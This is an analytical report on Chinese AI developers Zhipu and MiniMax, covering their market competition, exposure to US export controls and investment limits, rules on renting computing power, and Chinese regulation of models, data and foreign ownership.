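Zhipu's accounts suggest that competitive pressure was already severe in its cloud business. The gross margin there, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 76.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2024 and -0.4% in the first half of 2025. On-premise work still had a margin of 59.1%. Price cuts are a likely cause, though Zhipu may also have spent heavily on computing to win cloud customers it hoped would pay more later.

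MiniMax presents falling costs mostly as good news. CIC estimates that the average cost of running a model fell from about US$20 per million tokens at the end of 2022 to less than US$0.10 two years later, and expects it to keep falling about tenfold a year. Lower costs make more uses worthwhile. But if competition forces MiniMax to pass the whole saving on to customers, it would have to sell ten times as many tokens each year to keep its revenue steady.

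Customers can also switch suppliers easily. MiniMax reports that businesses often use three or more models and send each task to whichever suits it best. Both companies cite their high rankings on OpenRouter as evidence of demand, but OpenRouter is a marketplace of competing models, and developers can quickly switch between them.

Zhipu expects the industry to "consolidate rapidly" around a few leading developers because large models cost more and more to build. MiniMax warns that growth is attracting more competitors. Both could be right if fewer companies train the largest models while more companies build products with them. Consolidation would be dangerous for Zhipu, which had a strong position among independent companies but far less money than Alibaba or Tencent.

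### Open models after DeepSeek

Anyone can download and run an open model, while a closed model is available only through its developer or a licensed partner. In the industry section, Zhipu predicts that both will continue to grow. It expects open models to drive innovation and cooperation among developers, and closed models to lead in commercial use because they offer steadier performance and better support.

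This forecast is strange because Zhipu released its own flagship, GLM-4.5, as an open model. Businesses can download it for free and pay Zhipu to install, adapt and maintain it, so Zhipu also sells the support it associates with closed models for open ones. MiniMax, which has also released open models, M1 and M2, does not predict which kind will win. It argues that competition from open models makes closed developers work faster.

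The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the market in January 2025 when it released R1, an open reasoning model that competed with the best American ones. Baidu, whose chief executive had criticised open models, later released Ernie 4.5 openly, according to Hugging Face. By late 2025, Chinese open models had nearly 30% of global use, and several companies shared a market that DeepSeek had led almost alone, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

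Zhipu's own consultancy, Frost & Sullivan, soon produced figures that fit poorly with its forecast. It found that open models' share of business use in China rose from 44% in the first half of 2025 to 56% in the second, according to Aigazine's *China's AI usage jumps 263% as open-source models capture 56% market share*. Aigazine is a minor website, so the figures may be unreliable. They also measure tokens rather than revenue. If closed models cost three times as much per token, they would still have earned about 70% of the revenue in the second half.

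The trend continued in 2026 and spread beyond China. Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July. Closed models may still earn more, but their lead in commercial use looks much less secure than Zhipu predicted.

### How the two companies' positions changed in 2026

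Zhipu's revenue rose fivefold in the first half of 2026, to RMB953.9 million. Frost & Sullivan had expected the Chinese enterprise market to grow by 73% over the whole year. Zhipu must have gained share, found customers outside that market, or benefited from a market much larger than forecast, and probably did some of each.

The growth also made the rankings in the prospectuses out of date. Coding became Zhipu's main source of revenue, while MiniMax began earning more from developers and businesses than from consumers. The two companies had described largely separate markets when they listed, but six months later they were competing for many of the same programmers.

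They also faced the price competition they had warned about. Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters in August that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices and racing to release models, and that Zhipu was introducing cheaper products of its own. Zhipu still had HK$2.84 billion from its Hong Kong listing when it announced plans to raise RMB15 billion more in Shanghai. Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* took this as a sign that competition drove the plan more than an immediate shortage of cash did.

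Moonshot appears in neither company's ranking. By September it was reportedly planning to raise US$3 billion in its own Hong Kong listing, at a valuation of US$50 billion, according to Bamboo Works.

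## US export controls, investment limits and outside computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, which American developers can buy freely. The US Commerce Department imposed further restrictions on Zhipu on 16 January 2025 by adding it and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, which later kept American investors out of its share offering. MiniMax was not on the list when it went public. Both companies rent most of their computing power, and US export rules largely did not restrict such renting until November 2026.

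### What the Entity List forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, publishes the Entity List. Anyone who wants to supply a company on it must first work out whether US rules cover the item. They cover much more than goods shipped from America:

- items of US origin, wherever they are now
- foreign-made items in which controlled US content exceeds a minimum share, usually 25% of the value for goods going to China
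- foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain US software or technology, such as an advanced chip made in Taiwan with American equipment

The supplier then has to check whether a listed company is involved as purchaser, intermediary, recipient or final user. If so, the supplier needs a licence for whatever that company's entry specifies, which in Zhipu's case is everything that US rules cover. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, describe the usual policy on licence applications as a presumption of denial.

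The rules also apply to sales within China, so a distributor in Beijing needs the US government's permission to sell an American server to Zhipu.

The US already controlled exports of the most advanced chips to all of China, so the listing mainly affected Zhipu's access to everything else. An ordinary American laptop or database program normally needs no licence for export to China, but it needs one if Zhipu is the buyer. Zhipu can still use open-source software that anyone can download, because US rules generally do not cover published code. American companies and programmers can also buy from Zhipu, for example by paying for GLM tokens, because the licence requirement applies only to what Zhipu receives. BIS still advises caution in any dealings with a listed company.

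A supplier that breaks the rules is strictly liable, so it can be penalised even if it did not know it was breaking them. Zhipu could also be liable if it caused or helped with a violation, or bought something knowing that the sale was illegal. "Knowledge" includes being aware that a violation was highly probable, and the authorities can infer this awareness from a buyer's wilful avoidance of the facts. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was the greater of US$374,474 and twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal sale of US$10 million of servers could bring a civil penalty of up to US$20 million. Criminal penalties go up to US$1 million per violation and 20 years in prison.

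The United States would struggle to collect a fine from a company with little business there. Suppliers have more to lose, since BIS can also cut them off from American goods. A foreign supplier may therefore refuse to sell to Zhipu even when the law allows it.

### The reason for the listing

The Commerce Department said the companies it was adding to the US trade blacklist "advance China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. It added 25 Chinese entities that day, including 11 linked to the chip company Sophgo.

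The published explanation does not name any product, contract or military customer of Zhipu's, so outsiders cannot check it. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. They do not have to publish those facts, and the company need not have broken any export rules. Zhipu's large public-sector business and state-backed funding may have made it look closer to the Chinese state than MiniMax, but neither is evidence of military work.

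Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis, Cash reported for Reuters in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*. A company on the export control list can ask to be removed. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments then has 30 days to review the request, and the restrictions continue in the meantime.

Zhipu also said that being on the Entity List would not affect its business much. Its revenue more than quadrupled in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, which seems to support this. But most of that revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers, where the customer often provides the hardware. A chip shortage would hurt Zhipu's research and cloud service more. In January 2026, two weeks after its shares began trading, Zhipu cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth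 of the previous level because it was short of computing power. The Entity List was probably only part of the cause, since demand had also risen very quickly.

### Whether Zhipu's other companies can buy freely

Zhipu says in its prospectus that the restrictions do not apply to companies in its group that are "legally distinct" from the ten on the list. This accurately described BIS's position. A listing does not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries, parents or sister companies, but it does cover branches and divisions, which are legally part of the listed company.

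The distinction between a listed company and its unlisted subsidiaries is probably less useful to Zhipu than it sounds. BIS warns that an unlisted company acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed one is probably breaking the law. An unlisted Zhipu subsidiary may be allowed to buy American servers for its own accounts department, but it would look much more like a front if it used them to train the next GLM model for its parent. Nearly everything Zhipu sells depends on the same family of models, so it would be hard to keep a subsidiary's technical work separate from the parent's. Zhipu says it applies its compliance measures to the whole group "in abundance of caution", which suggests that its lawyers did not want to rely on the distinction.

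The compliance-data company Kharon found that some other Chinese companies had responded to being put on the US Entity List by setting up new subsidiaries, which were free of US restrictions. Zhipu's table of main subsidiaries shows no sign of this. The two companies in it date from September and October 2024, a few months before Zhipu was added to the list.

BIS tried to end the practice with its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any company in which one or more listed companies hold a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly (BIS, 2025). If Zhipu owned 30% of a joint venture and another listed company owned 25%, the joint venture would be restricted even though neither controlled it.

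The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Zhipu published its prospectus during the suspension, so the statement about distinct companies was correct at the time, but a change in trade policy could quickly make it wrong.

The one-year US suspension of expanded end-user controls for affiliates was due to end in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months from 10 November, and links the extension to the eighth round of trade talks between the two countries.

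In early December 2026, the Entity List restrictions still do not apply to Zhipu subsidiaries that are not on the list themselves, unless they act for a company that is. If the suspension ends in January without another extension, the restrictions will apply to any of these subsidiaries that Zhipu owns at least half of. Whether that happens depends more on the trade talks than on anything Zhipu does.

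### Tariffs and the trade truce

Both governments' suspensions are part of the wider trade conflict that Zhipu describes in another risk factor. It mentions the tariffs the United States announced in April 2025, the retaliation by other governments, and the joint statement in May in which China and the United States agreed to reduce tariffs. Zhipu warns that nobody can be sure how the tensions will develop.

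Tariffs pose little direct danger to Zhipu because they tax goods crossing a border, and Zhipu mostly sells software and services. Only 9.8% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from outside mainland China, and very little of that came from the United States. The indirect effects could be much larger, because when trade relations worsen, each government looks for ways to put pressure on the other, and export controls are among the strongest.

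### Who could buy Zhipu's shares

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, is meant to stop American money and expertise from helping China develop certain sensitive technologies. It applies to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone in the United States. For AI developers, the treatment depends partly on how much computation went into training their models:

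- Above 10²³ operations, a US investor must report the investment to the Treasury.
- Above 10²⁵ operations, the investment is prohibited.

Systems intended for military use or mass surveillance can fall under the ban whatever their size.

Zhipu's lawyers advised that its work was of the kind that US investors must report. A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. GLM-4.5 uses 32 billion of its 355 billion parameters at a time, and Zhipu trained it on 23 trillion tokens:

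6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (23 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴

That is 44 times the reporting threshold but less than half the threshold for a ban. But the Treasury also bans investment in any company on the Entity List that does AI work covered by the rule, even if that work would otherwise only need to be reported, so US funds could not buy Zhipu's new shares. If Zhipu had not been on the Entity List, a US fund could probably have bought shares in the offering and filed a report.

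The US investment limits exempt publicly traded securities, so whether a US investor could buy Zhipu shares depended on when it bought them. A US pension fund, for example, could not apply for shares at the offer price before the 5 January 2026 deadline, but it could buy them on the exchange when trading began on 8 January, without notifying the Treasury. The shares rose about 13% that day, so the fund would have paid more by waiting.

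The distinction has some logic, because money paid in the offering goes to Zhipu, which can spend it on research, while money paid on the exchange goes to whoever is selling. Early investors may also bring advice and contacts that someone buying a few shares on the exchange would not. But American buyers on the exchange can still help Zhipu indirectly by raising the share price, since a higher price lets the company raise more money when it next issues shares.

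Zhipu warned that the restriction could make it harder to raise funds and reduce the price and liquidity of its shares. So far the effect on fundraising looks small. Zhipu's sale of new Hong Kong shares in September 2026 raised more than three times as much as its original offering, and its convertible bonds raised even more. Zhipu might have got better terms with unrestricted access to American investors, but it did not need that access to raise the money.

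Zhipu noted that the US government had proposed in February 2025 to extend the rule to more technologies. In December 2025 Congress wrote a version of the rule into law and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations.

### Why MiniMax is in a different position

The outbound rule is also relevant to MiniMax, as a Chinese AI developer. Its M2 model uses 10 billion parameters at a time and would pass the reporting threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, far fewer than developers now typically use. An American who invested in MiniMax privately in 2025 therefore probably had to file a report. The rule would have banned the investment outright only if the model had been much larger or had a military or surveillance purpose, or if MiniMax had been on the Entity List.

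| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | On it since January 2025, with nine subsidiaries | Not on it when it listed |
| Ordinary US products | Licence needed | Usually no licence needed |
| Advanced AI chips for use in China | Licence needed because of both the chip and the buyer | Licence needed because of the chip |
| Private US investment before listing | Banned from January 2025 | Probably allowed, with a report to the Treasury |
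| US purchases on the exchange | Allowed | Allowed |

In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to ship certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. This could help MiniMax or one of its suppliers, but Zhipu would still face the separate restrictions that come with being on the Entity List.

BIS has not explained why it listed Zhipu but not MiniMax. ChinaTalk noted that MiniMax sells mostly to consumers and has sought less government money than Zhipu, so officials may have seen less reason to connect it with the Chinese state. They may also not have got round to listing it. In January 2025 MiniMax was less prominent than it is now and had not yet released its models for coding and agents.

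In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, most of the total for the three companies. The accusation comes from a competitor and is not a government finding. But BIS can list a company without showing that it broke export rules, so allegations like this could support the case for listing MiniMax.

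### How both companies came to depend on rented computing

Zhipu's computing fees rose from 17.3% of its research spending in 2022, or about RMB15 million, to 72% in the first half of 2025, or RMB1,145 million. At US$2 per chip per hour, which is only a rough guess at what Zhipu paid, the latter amount would rent around 18,000 advanced chips continuously for six months.

Zhipu has also changed how it gets its computing power. ChinaTalk found that some of Zhipu's largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 were of computing hardware, so the company must have owned at least some machines. By 2025 all five of its largest suppliers were cloud providers. All the cloud suppliers it disclosed were Chinese, and they changed from year to year.

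MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and pays outside companies to label data and moderate content, an approach it calls a "light-asset" strategy. ChinaTalk worked out that five of its cloud suppliers were Chinese, two were based in Singapore, and one was incorporated in both places. MiniMax names cloud services for training as the main reason its operating expenses rose from US$14.4 million in 2022 to US$290.4 million in 2024.

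Renting computing power makes sense for young companies like Zhipu and MiniMax. They avoid spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips that may be out of date in three years, and they can rent more when training a large model and less afterwards. But a cloud provider can raise its prices or give its best chips to someone else. Some of the largest Chinese cloud providers, including Alibaba, also develop competing models, so when chips are scarce they must choose between their own researchers and their customers.

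Renting also let Chinese companies legally train models on chips that they could not legally import. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If a researcher in Shanghai logged into a data centre in Singapore, the chips stayed in Singapore and only data crossed the border.

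Zhipu also benefited from this reasoning, despite being on the US Entity List, because renting time on a chip is different from receiving the chip. The size of the benefit depended on where its suppliers kept their machines. A Chinese cloud company may run data centres in Singapore or Malaysia as well as in China, so the suppliers' nationality does not show which chips Zhipu was using.

### The Remote Access Security Act

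In its prospectus, Zhipu warned investors that the United States might restrict the rental of outside computing power. It named the Remote Access Security Act, which members of Congress had reintroduced in April 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously supported.

US export law lets BIS control exports of an item, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access to that list. BIS could then require a licence when someone in China used a controlled chip in Singapore over the internet, just as it can when someone ships the chip to China. BIS would still have to write rules on which chips, users and purposes needed a licence, so the bill would not by itself ban all such rentals.

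The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, days after the two listings. The Senate has not yet voted on it.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Zhipu had also warned that the government could restrict rentals by amending its existing export regulations instead of passing a new law. It did so less than 11 months after the prospectus, with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. According to a BIS press release (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around restrictions on American technology.

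Unlike the bill, which would regulate access, BIS regulates the supply of chips to data centres. Anyone supplying advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

BIS measures the amount in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The threshold is 12 million. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,824, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would need nearly six months to train GLM-4.5. They are about 4% of the 18,000 chips that Zhipu's 2025 spending might have rented. A Chinese developer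 could stay below the threshold and still rent enough computing power to run experiments or train a small model, but not enough to keep up with the leading American companies.

Suppliers will find it hard to stay under the threshold through technicalities. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share work. BIS also applies the rule to a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later starts renting them to Chinese ones. A foreign-made server containing a controlled American chip is covered even if the chip is a small part of the server's value.

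Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, BIS may restrict their future supplies. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, but not the training of foundation models.

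Suppliers may also worry about their earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls some of what BIS wrote about the legal status of those rentals "contestable". If BIS believes that some of the rentals were already illegal, a cautious provider might drop Chinese customers without waiting for a decision on its licence. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

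MiniMax looks more exposed than Zhipu because at least two of its suppliers were based in Singapore. BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, though American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Data centres in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese developers may therefore be hard to expand, even if they keep their existing chips.

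Outsiders cannot calculate the effect on either company, because it depends on how many foreign chips each was renting in November. If MiniMax used Singapore mainly to run finished models for nearby customers, its service might slow somewhat and its costs might rise. If it needed Singapore to train its next large model, losing access would be far more serious.

### MiniMax's foreign users and Singapore companies

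Zhipu's geopolitical risk comes mostly from limits on what it can buy, while MiniMax also risks losing access to foreign markets. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025. ChinaTalk, citing the app-data company Sensor Tower, reported that the United States was among the top three countries by number of users for MiniMax's Talkie app.

An export control would not stop Americans from using Talkie, but other US laws might. The 2024 law meant to force the sale of TikTok also covers other apps with more than a million monthly users if users can share content on them and a company from China or another "foreign adversary" controls them. If the president designates such an app a significant threat to national security, its owner must sell it or lose access to American app stores. Talkie users create characters that other people can talk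 to, so the app might well qualify. However, TikTok stayed available in the United States long after the law's deadline, and Talkie is far less important politically.

MiniMax gives geopolitical risk less prominence than its business would justify. The five principal risks in its 2025 annual report do not include geopolitics, even though the company depends on foreign customers, foreign app stores and, to some extent, foreign data centres. Zhipu, which had to explain its place on the US Entity List, discussed trade policy and export controls at length in its prospectus, although it earned less than a tenth of its revenue abroad. MiniMax was not on the list.

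MiniMax has two major subsidiaries in Singapore, Subsup (set up in 2022) and Nanonoble (2024). Subsup publishes Talkie. Local companies make it easier to sign contracts and collect payments abroad, and a Singaporean name in an app store may put off fewer customers than a Chinese one.

It offers much less protection from US rules. Under the November 2026 rule, a customer's status depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. MiniMax's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Shanghai, so a data centre that rents chips to Nanonoble must count them as chips for a Chinese company.

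If BIS put MiniMax on the Entity List while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, its subsidiaries Subsup and Nanonoble could still buy American products for themselves unless BIS also listed them by name. If the suspension had ended, the restrictions would apply to them automatically, assuming MiniMax owned at least half of each.

ChinaTalk wondered why MiniMax had not left China, as the agent developer Manus did when it moved to Singapore. Actually moving its headquarters could change how the United States treats MiniMax, which a subsidiary cannot do. But MiniMax would have to persuade its researchers to leave Shanghai, deal with the Chinese government's objections and probably give up its plan for a Shanghai listing. It would still have a Chinese founder and Chinese investors, so American officials might not trust it much more.

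### Chinese chips and Zhipu's new money

Zhipu has made progress in using Chinese chips as an alternative to American ones. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained from start to finish on Huawei's Ascend chips. Later that year it adapted GLM-5.3-Flash to run on Chinese chips, with help from one of its own AI agents.

GLM-Image was a useful demonstration but a fairly easy test. It has about 16 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GLM-4.5. Training a flagship language model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can interrupt the whole job. Running a finished model is easier because the work divides into many separate requests. Zhipu will most likely move everyday use to Chinese chips first and keep the best American chips it can rent for training.

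US rules can apply even to Chinese chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate them, because Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology. The United States has little power to enforce the rules inside China, but the warning could deter customers and data centres elsewhere. BIS's November 2026 rule also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. That could reduce the supply of Chinese alternatives just as demand for them rises.

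Zhipu now has much more money to spend on infrastructure. Its computing bill for 2025 was about RMB2.3 billion, if computing took the same share of research spending all year as in the first half. Zhipu raised more than RMB30 billion, about 13 times that bill, by selling shares and bonds in September 2026. It will not spend all of that money on computing, however, and its computing needs are growing quickly.

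When Zhipu wrote its prospectus, it had to worry about affording enough computing power. It is now more likely to run short of chips than of money. More cash can help Zhipu reserve capacity early, outbid smaller customers and pay engineers to adapt its models to Chinese hardware, but it cannot get the company a US export licence.

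## Chinese rules on models, data and foreign capital

Chinese regulators must clear Zhipu's and MiniMax's models before the public in China can use them. China has no single AI law like the European Union's. The law firm HSF Kramer describes Chinese AI regulation as a mixture of rules for particular uses of AI, technical standards, and general laws on data, cybersecurity and foreign investment. The general laws also shaped the two companies' ownership structures and how they listed.

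### From training data to public release

The central rules for both companies are in the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other government bodies.

The measures apply from the training stage. According to MiniMax's risk factors, developers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to make their data more accurate, objective and diverse. This wording is a concession to developers, because the CAC's April 2023 draft would have made them guarantee these qualities, which nobody training on trillions of tokens could do. The Chinese law firm Han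 Kun (2023) noted that the final measures were more tolerant of immature services.

The national standards committee TC260 set numerical thresholds for some of these duties in a 2024 technical document. Before collecting data from a source, a developer should check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. After training, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

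A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm with the CAC. Officials define such services broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The model itself needs a separate filing, which works much like a licence because officials test the model and the company waits for their approval before opening it to the public. Zhipu and MiniMax were both in the first group of developers to be approved, at the end of August 2023.

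Once the service is open, the provider is legally the producer of whatever the model generates. It answers for the text as if it had published it, whereas a social network mostly has to deal with illegal posts by its users. Chambers' *Navigating the Legal Requirements of Generative Artificial Intelligence in China* lists the forbidden content, which includes anything that endangers the party-state, incites separatism, spreads ethnic hatred, or is pornographic or false. A provider that discovers such content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

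Synthetic images, video and voices also come under the deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023. Providers must check users' real names, manage content and mark synthetic material, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A service that lets users edit someone's face or voice must tell them to get that person's consent.

Since September 2025, separate labelling measures have required AI-generated content to carry one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. MiniMax writes that some of its products' outputs "may feature our proprietary watermarks". A company logo on a video does not meet the Chinese requirement unless it also makes clear that the video came from AI.

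### Which products the content rules cover

The 2023 measures apply to only part of each company's business. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, the draft covered all generative AI services, but the final version covers only those offered to the public in China and exempts internal use and research. Zou and Zhang's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* also describes the measures as aimed at public-facing AI.

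Most of Zhipu's revenue comes from on-premise deployment. The measures mostly do not apply when a bank installs GLM for its own staff, because the public cannot use it. They do apply if the bank uses GLM to answer customers' questions, but the bank then becomes a provider too. Zhipu is more exposed to the measures through its own chatbot and its cloud service, because a company that offers a model through a programming interface also counts as a provider.

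MiniMax serves the public, but mostly outside China. It earned US$21.4 million, or 27.0% of its revenue, in mainland China in 2025, according to its annual report. The content rules apply to Xingye but not to its foreign version, Talkie. The rules are harder for MiniMax to follow than for Zhipu because Xingye's users create their own characters and hold long private conversations that no moderator could read in full.

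### Where the companies admit they may not comply

Zhipu acknowledges in its prospectus that it cannot be sure it filters purchased and public data well enough to comply with the rules. Nobody can read a training set of trillions of tokens, so developers rely on software that looks for banned words and suspicious patterns, and the software misses things. A supplier may also have sold data it had no right to sell. If regulators objected to part of the data after training, Zhipu could not simply delete it from the finished model.

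MiniMax is more doubtful about its models' output. It has measures to find and restrict prohibited content, but cannot guarantee that they will catch everything in time or that all generated content will be legal. It also admits that its training data may include material it lacked permission to use, though it presents this as a copyright problem.

The two companies also differ in how openly they identify the rules as Chinese. MiniMax warns that internet companies may not display content that is "obscene, superstitious, fraudulent, violent or defamatory" or that impairs "the national dignity of certain countries". Chinese internet companies listed in New York have long used nearly the same sentence, with "China" in place of "certain countries". MiniMax also puts its warnings about Chinese currency, tax and investment law under a heading about "the geographic markets in which we operate".

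MiniMax's lawyers may have wanted wording that also applied to Singapore and the United States. This wording suits a company that wants to look global, but makes it harder for investors to see that most of these risks come from one government.

### Data laws and cybersecurity review

Three laws govern how the companies handle data. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 sets security duties for anyone operating a network. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires stricter protection for data whose loss or misuse would do more harm to the country or the public. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, covers information about individuals and allows fines of up to RMB50 million or 5% of the previous year's revenue for serious violations.

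On 2025 figures, 5% of revenue would be about RMB36 million for Zhipu and US$4 million for MiniMax, so both companies risk more from the fixed RMB50 million. For Zhipu, the 5% becomes the larger amount once annual revenue passes RMB1 billion, a level its revenue nearly reached in the first half of 2026 alone.

Zhipu discusses these laws in its risk factors and warns that concerns about its handling of data could harm the business "even if unfounded". MiniMax describes the laws in its regulatory overview, but in its risk factors it treats data mainly as something hackers might steal. The opposite emphasis would have made more sense, because MiniMax holds the private conversations of millions of people, while much of the data that Zhipu's models process never leaves its customers' computers.

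A platform with personal information on more than a million users must apply for a cybersecurity review before it lists abroad. China introduced this requirement after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in 2021 against regulators' wishes. Officials had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores and later fined the company more than RMB8 billion.

China requires internet platforms that hold personal data on more than a million users to undergo a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. MiniMax has far more users than that, so it would have needed a review to list in New York. Chinese lawyers generally interpret "abroad" as excluding Hong Kong, so it did not need one to list there. Officials can still review any company whose data processing might affect national security.

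The government can also designate a company as an operator of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks in fields such as telecommunications, energy, transport and finance whose failure would seriously harm the country. An operator must store personal information and important data in China, and needs a security review before buying technology that might affect national security.

MiniMax's companion and video apps are unlikely to qualify for this status. Zhipu is closer to qualifying because it works for telecommunications companies and city transport departments. Even if the government never designates Zhipu, some of its customers probably have the status already and might need a review before buying its models. That could delay a contract, though a Chinese supplier would probably pass the review more easily than a foreign one.

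### Sending data out of China

In March 2024, China relaxed its rules on exporting personal information. For companies that do not operate critical infrastructure, the requirements now depend mainly on how many people's information they have sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| People affected | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000, with no sensitive information | None |
| 100,000 to 1 million, or fewer than 10,000 if the information is sensitive | A standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification |
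| More than 1 million, or at least 10,000 if the information is sensitive | A government security assessment |

Zhipu writes only that "there may be circumstances" in which it transfers data abroad as it grows. That is reasonable for a company with so little foreign business.

MiniMax depends more on an exemption described in its prospectus. The exemption covers information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again, as long as the company adds no Chinese personal information or important data to it. Without the exemption, MiniMax might need clearance to send an American user's Talkie data back out of China after processing it in Shanghai. To use the exemption, MiniMax has to keep its Chinese and foreign users' data apart.

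The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. Several Hollywood studios have sued MiniMax for copyright infringement in California. If the court ordered MiniMax to hand over training records kept in Shanghai, the company might have to disobey either the court or Chinese law. MiniMax describes the ban in its regulatory overview but does not connect it to the lawsuit in its risk factors.

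### Foreign ownership and MiniMax's licences

China does not limit foreign investment in generative AI as such, but the law firm CMS notes that an AI service must follow the limits of any restricted industry it enters. The most relevant is a 50% cap on foreign ownership in most value-added telecommunications services, which include many commercial websites and apps. Operators of these sites and apps need an internet information licence, usually called an ICP licence. Foreigners may not invest at all in online video programme services or most internet culture businesses.

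MiniMax's parent company has been registered in the Cayman Islands since June 2021. Its mainland subsidiaries therefore count as foreign-invested, even though MiniMax's founder is Chinese, and a wholly owned subsidiary could not hold the licence.

Until 2025, MiniMax used an ownership structure common among Chinese internet companies. Yan Junjie and an employee, Pan Lin, were the registered owners of Shanghai MiniMax, which held the licence, while contracts gave a MiniMax subsidiary control of the company. Investors in such a structure do not own the licensed company and have to trust Chinese courts to enforce the contracts.

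MiniMax replaced this arrangement in the months before its listing:

1. In April 2025, Yan and Pan set up a new company, Shanghai Jizhi Wujie, which Yan owns 99% of. It has a wholly owned subsidiary, Shanghai Jizhi Zongheng.
2. In May, an unnamed foreign investor paid RMB20,303 into Shanghai MiniMax's registered capital and received 1% of it.
3. Later that month, a wholly owned MiniMax subsidiary bought all of Shanghai MiniMax for RMB9.9 million.
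4. In June, MiniMax ended the contracts. It moved the domain names for Xingye and Hailuo AI and two software copyrights to Yan's new companies for RMB4.36 million, and those companies took over the ICP licences.

MiniMax does not explain why the foreign investor briefly held a stake. The likely reason is a rule that an offshore company needs government approval to buy a purely domestic business from the people who control both. A business with a small foreign shareholder is no longer purely domestic, so the purchase would not need this approval.

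The new structure is better for investors in one way, because MiniMax now owns Shanghai MiniMax outright. But Yan owns the companies that hold the licences, and MiniMax no longer has contracts that give it control over those companies. MiniMax plays down their importance, saying that they provide routine updates, content uploading, marketing and other support while it runs the underlying technology, and that it believes it could buy the same services elsewhere. Yan is on both sides of the service agreement, so the Hong Kong exchange treats it as a connected transaction, which MiniMax must disclose and keep within annual limits.

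MiniMax's lawyers confirmed that the foreign investment restrictions stopped applying to the group in June 2025. Their conclusion depends on regulators accepting that the company developing and managing Xingye's technology does not need the licence itself. If regulators disagreed, MiniMax might have to restructure again or stop offering some of its apps in mainland China. This would hurt its business, but most of its revenue comes from other markets.

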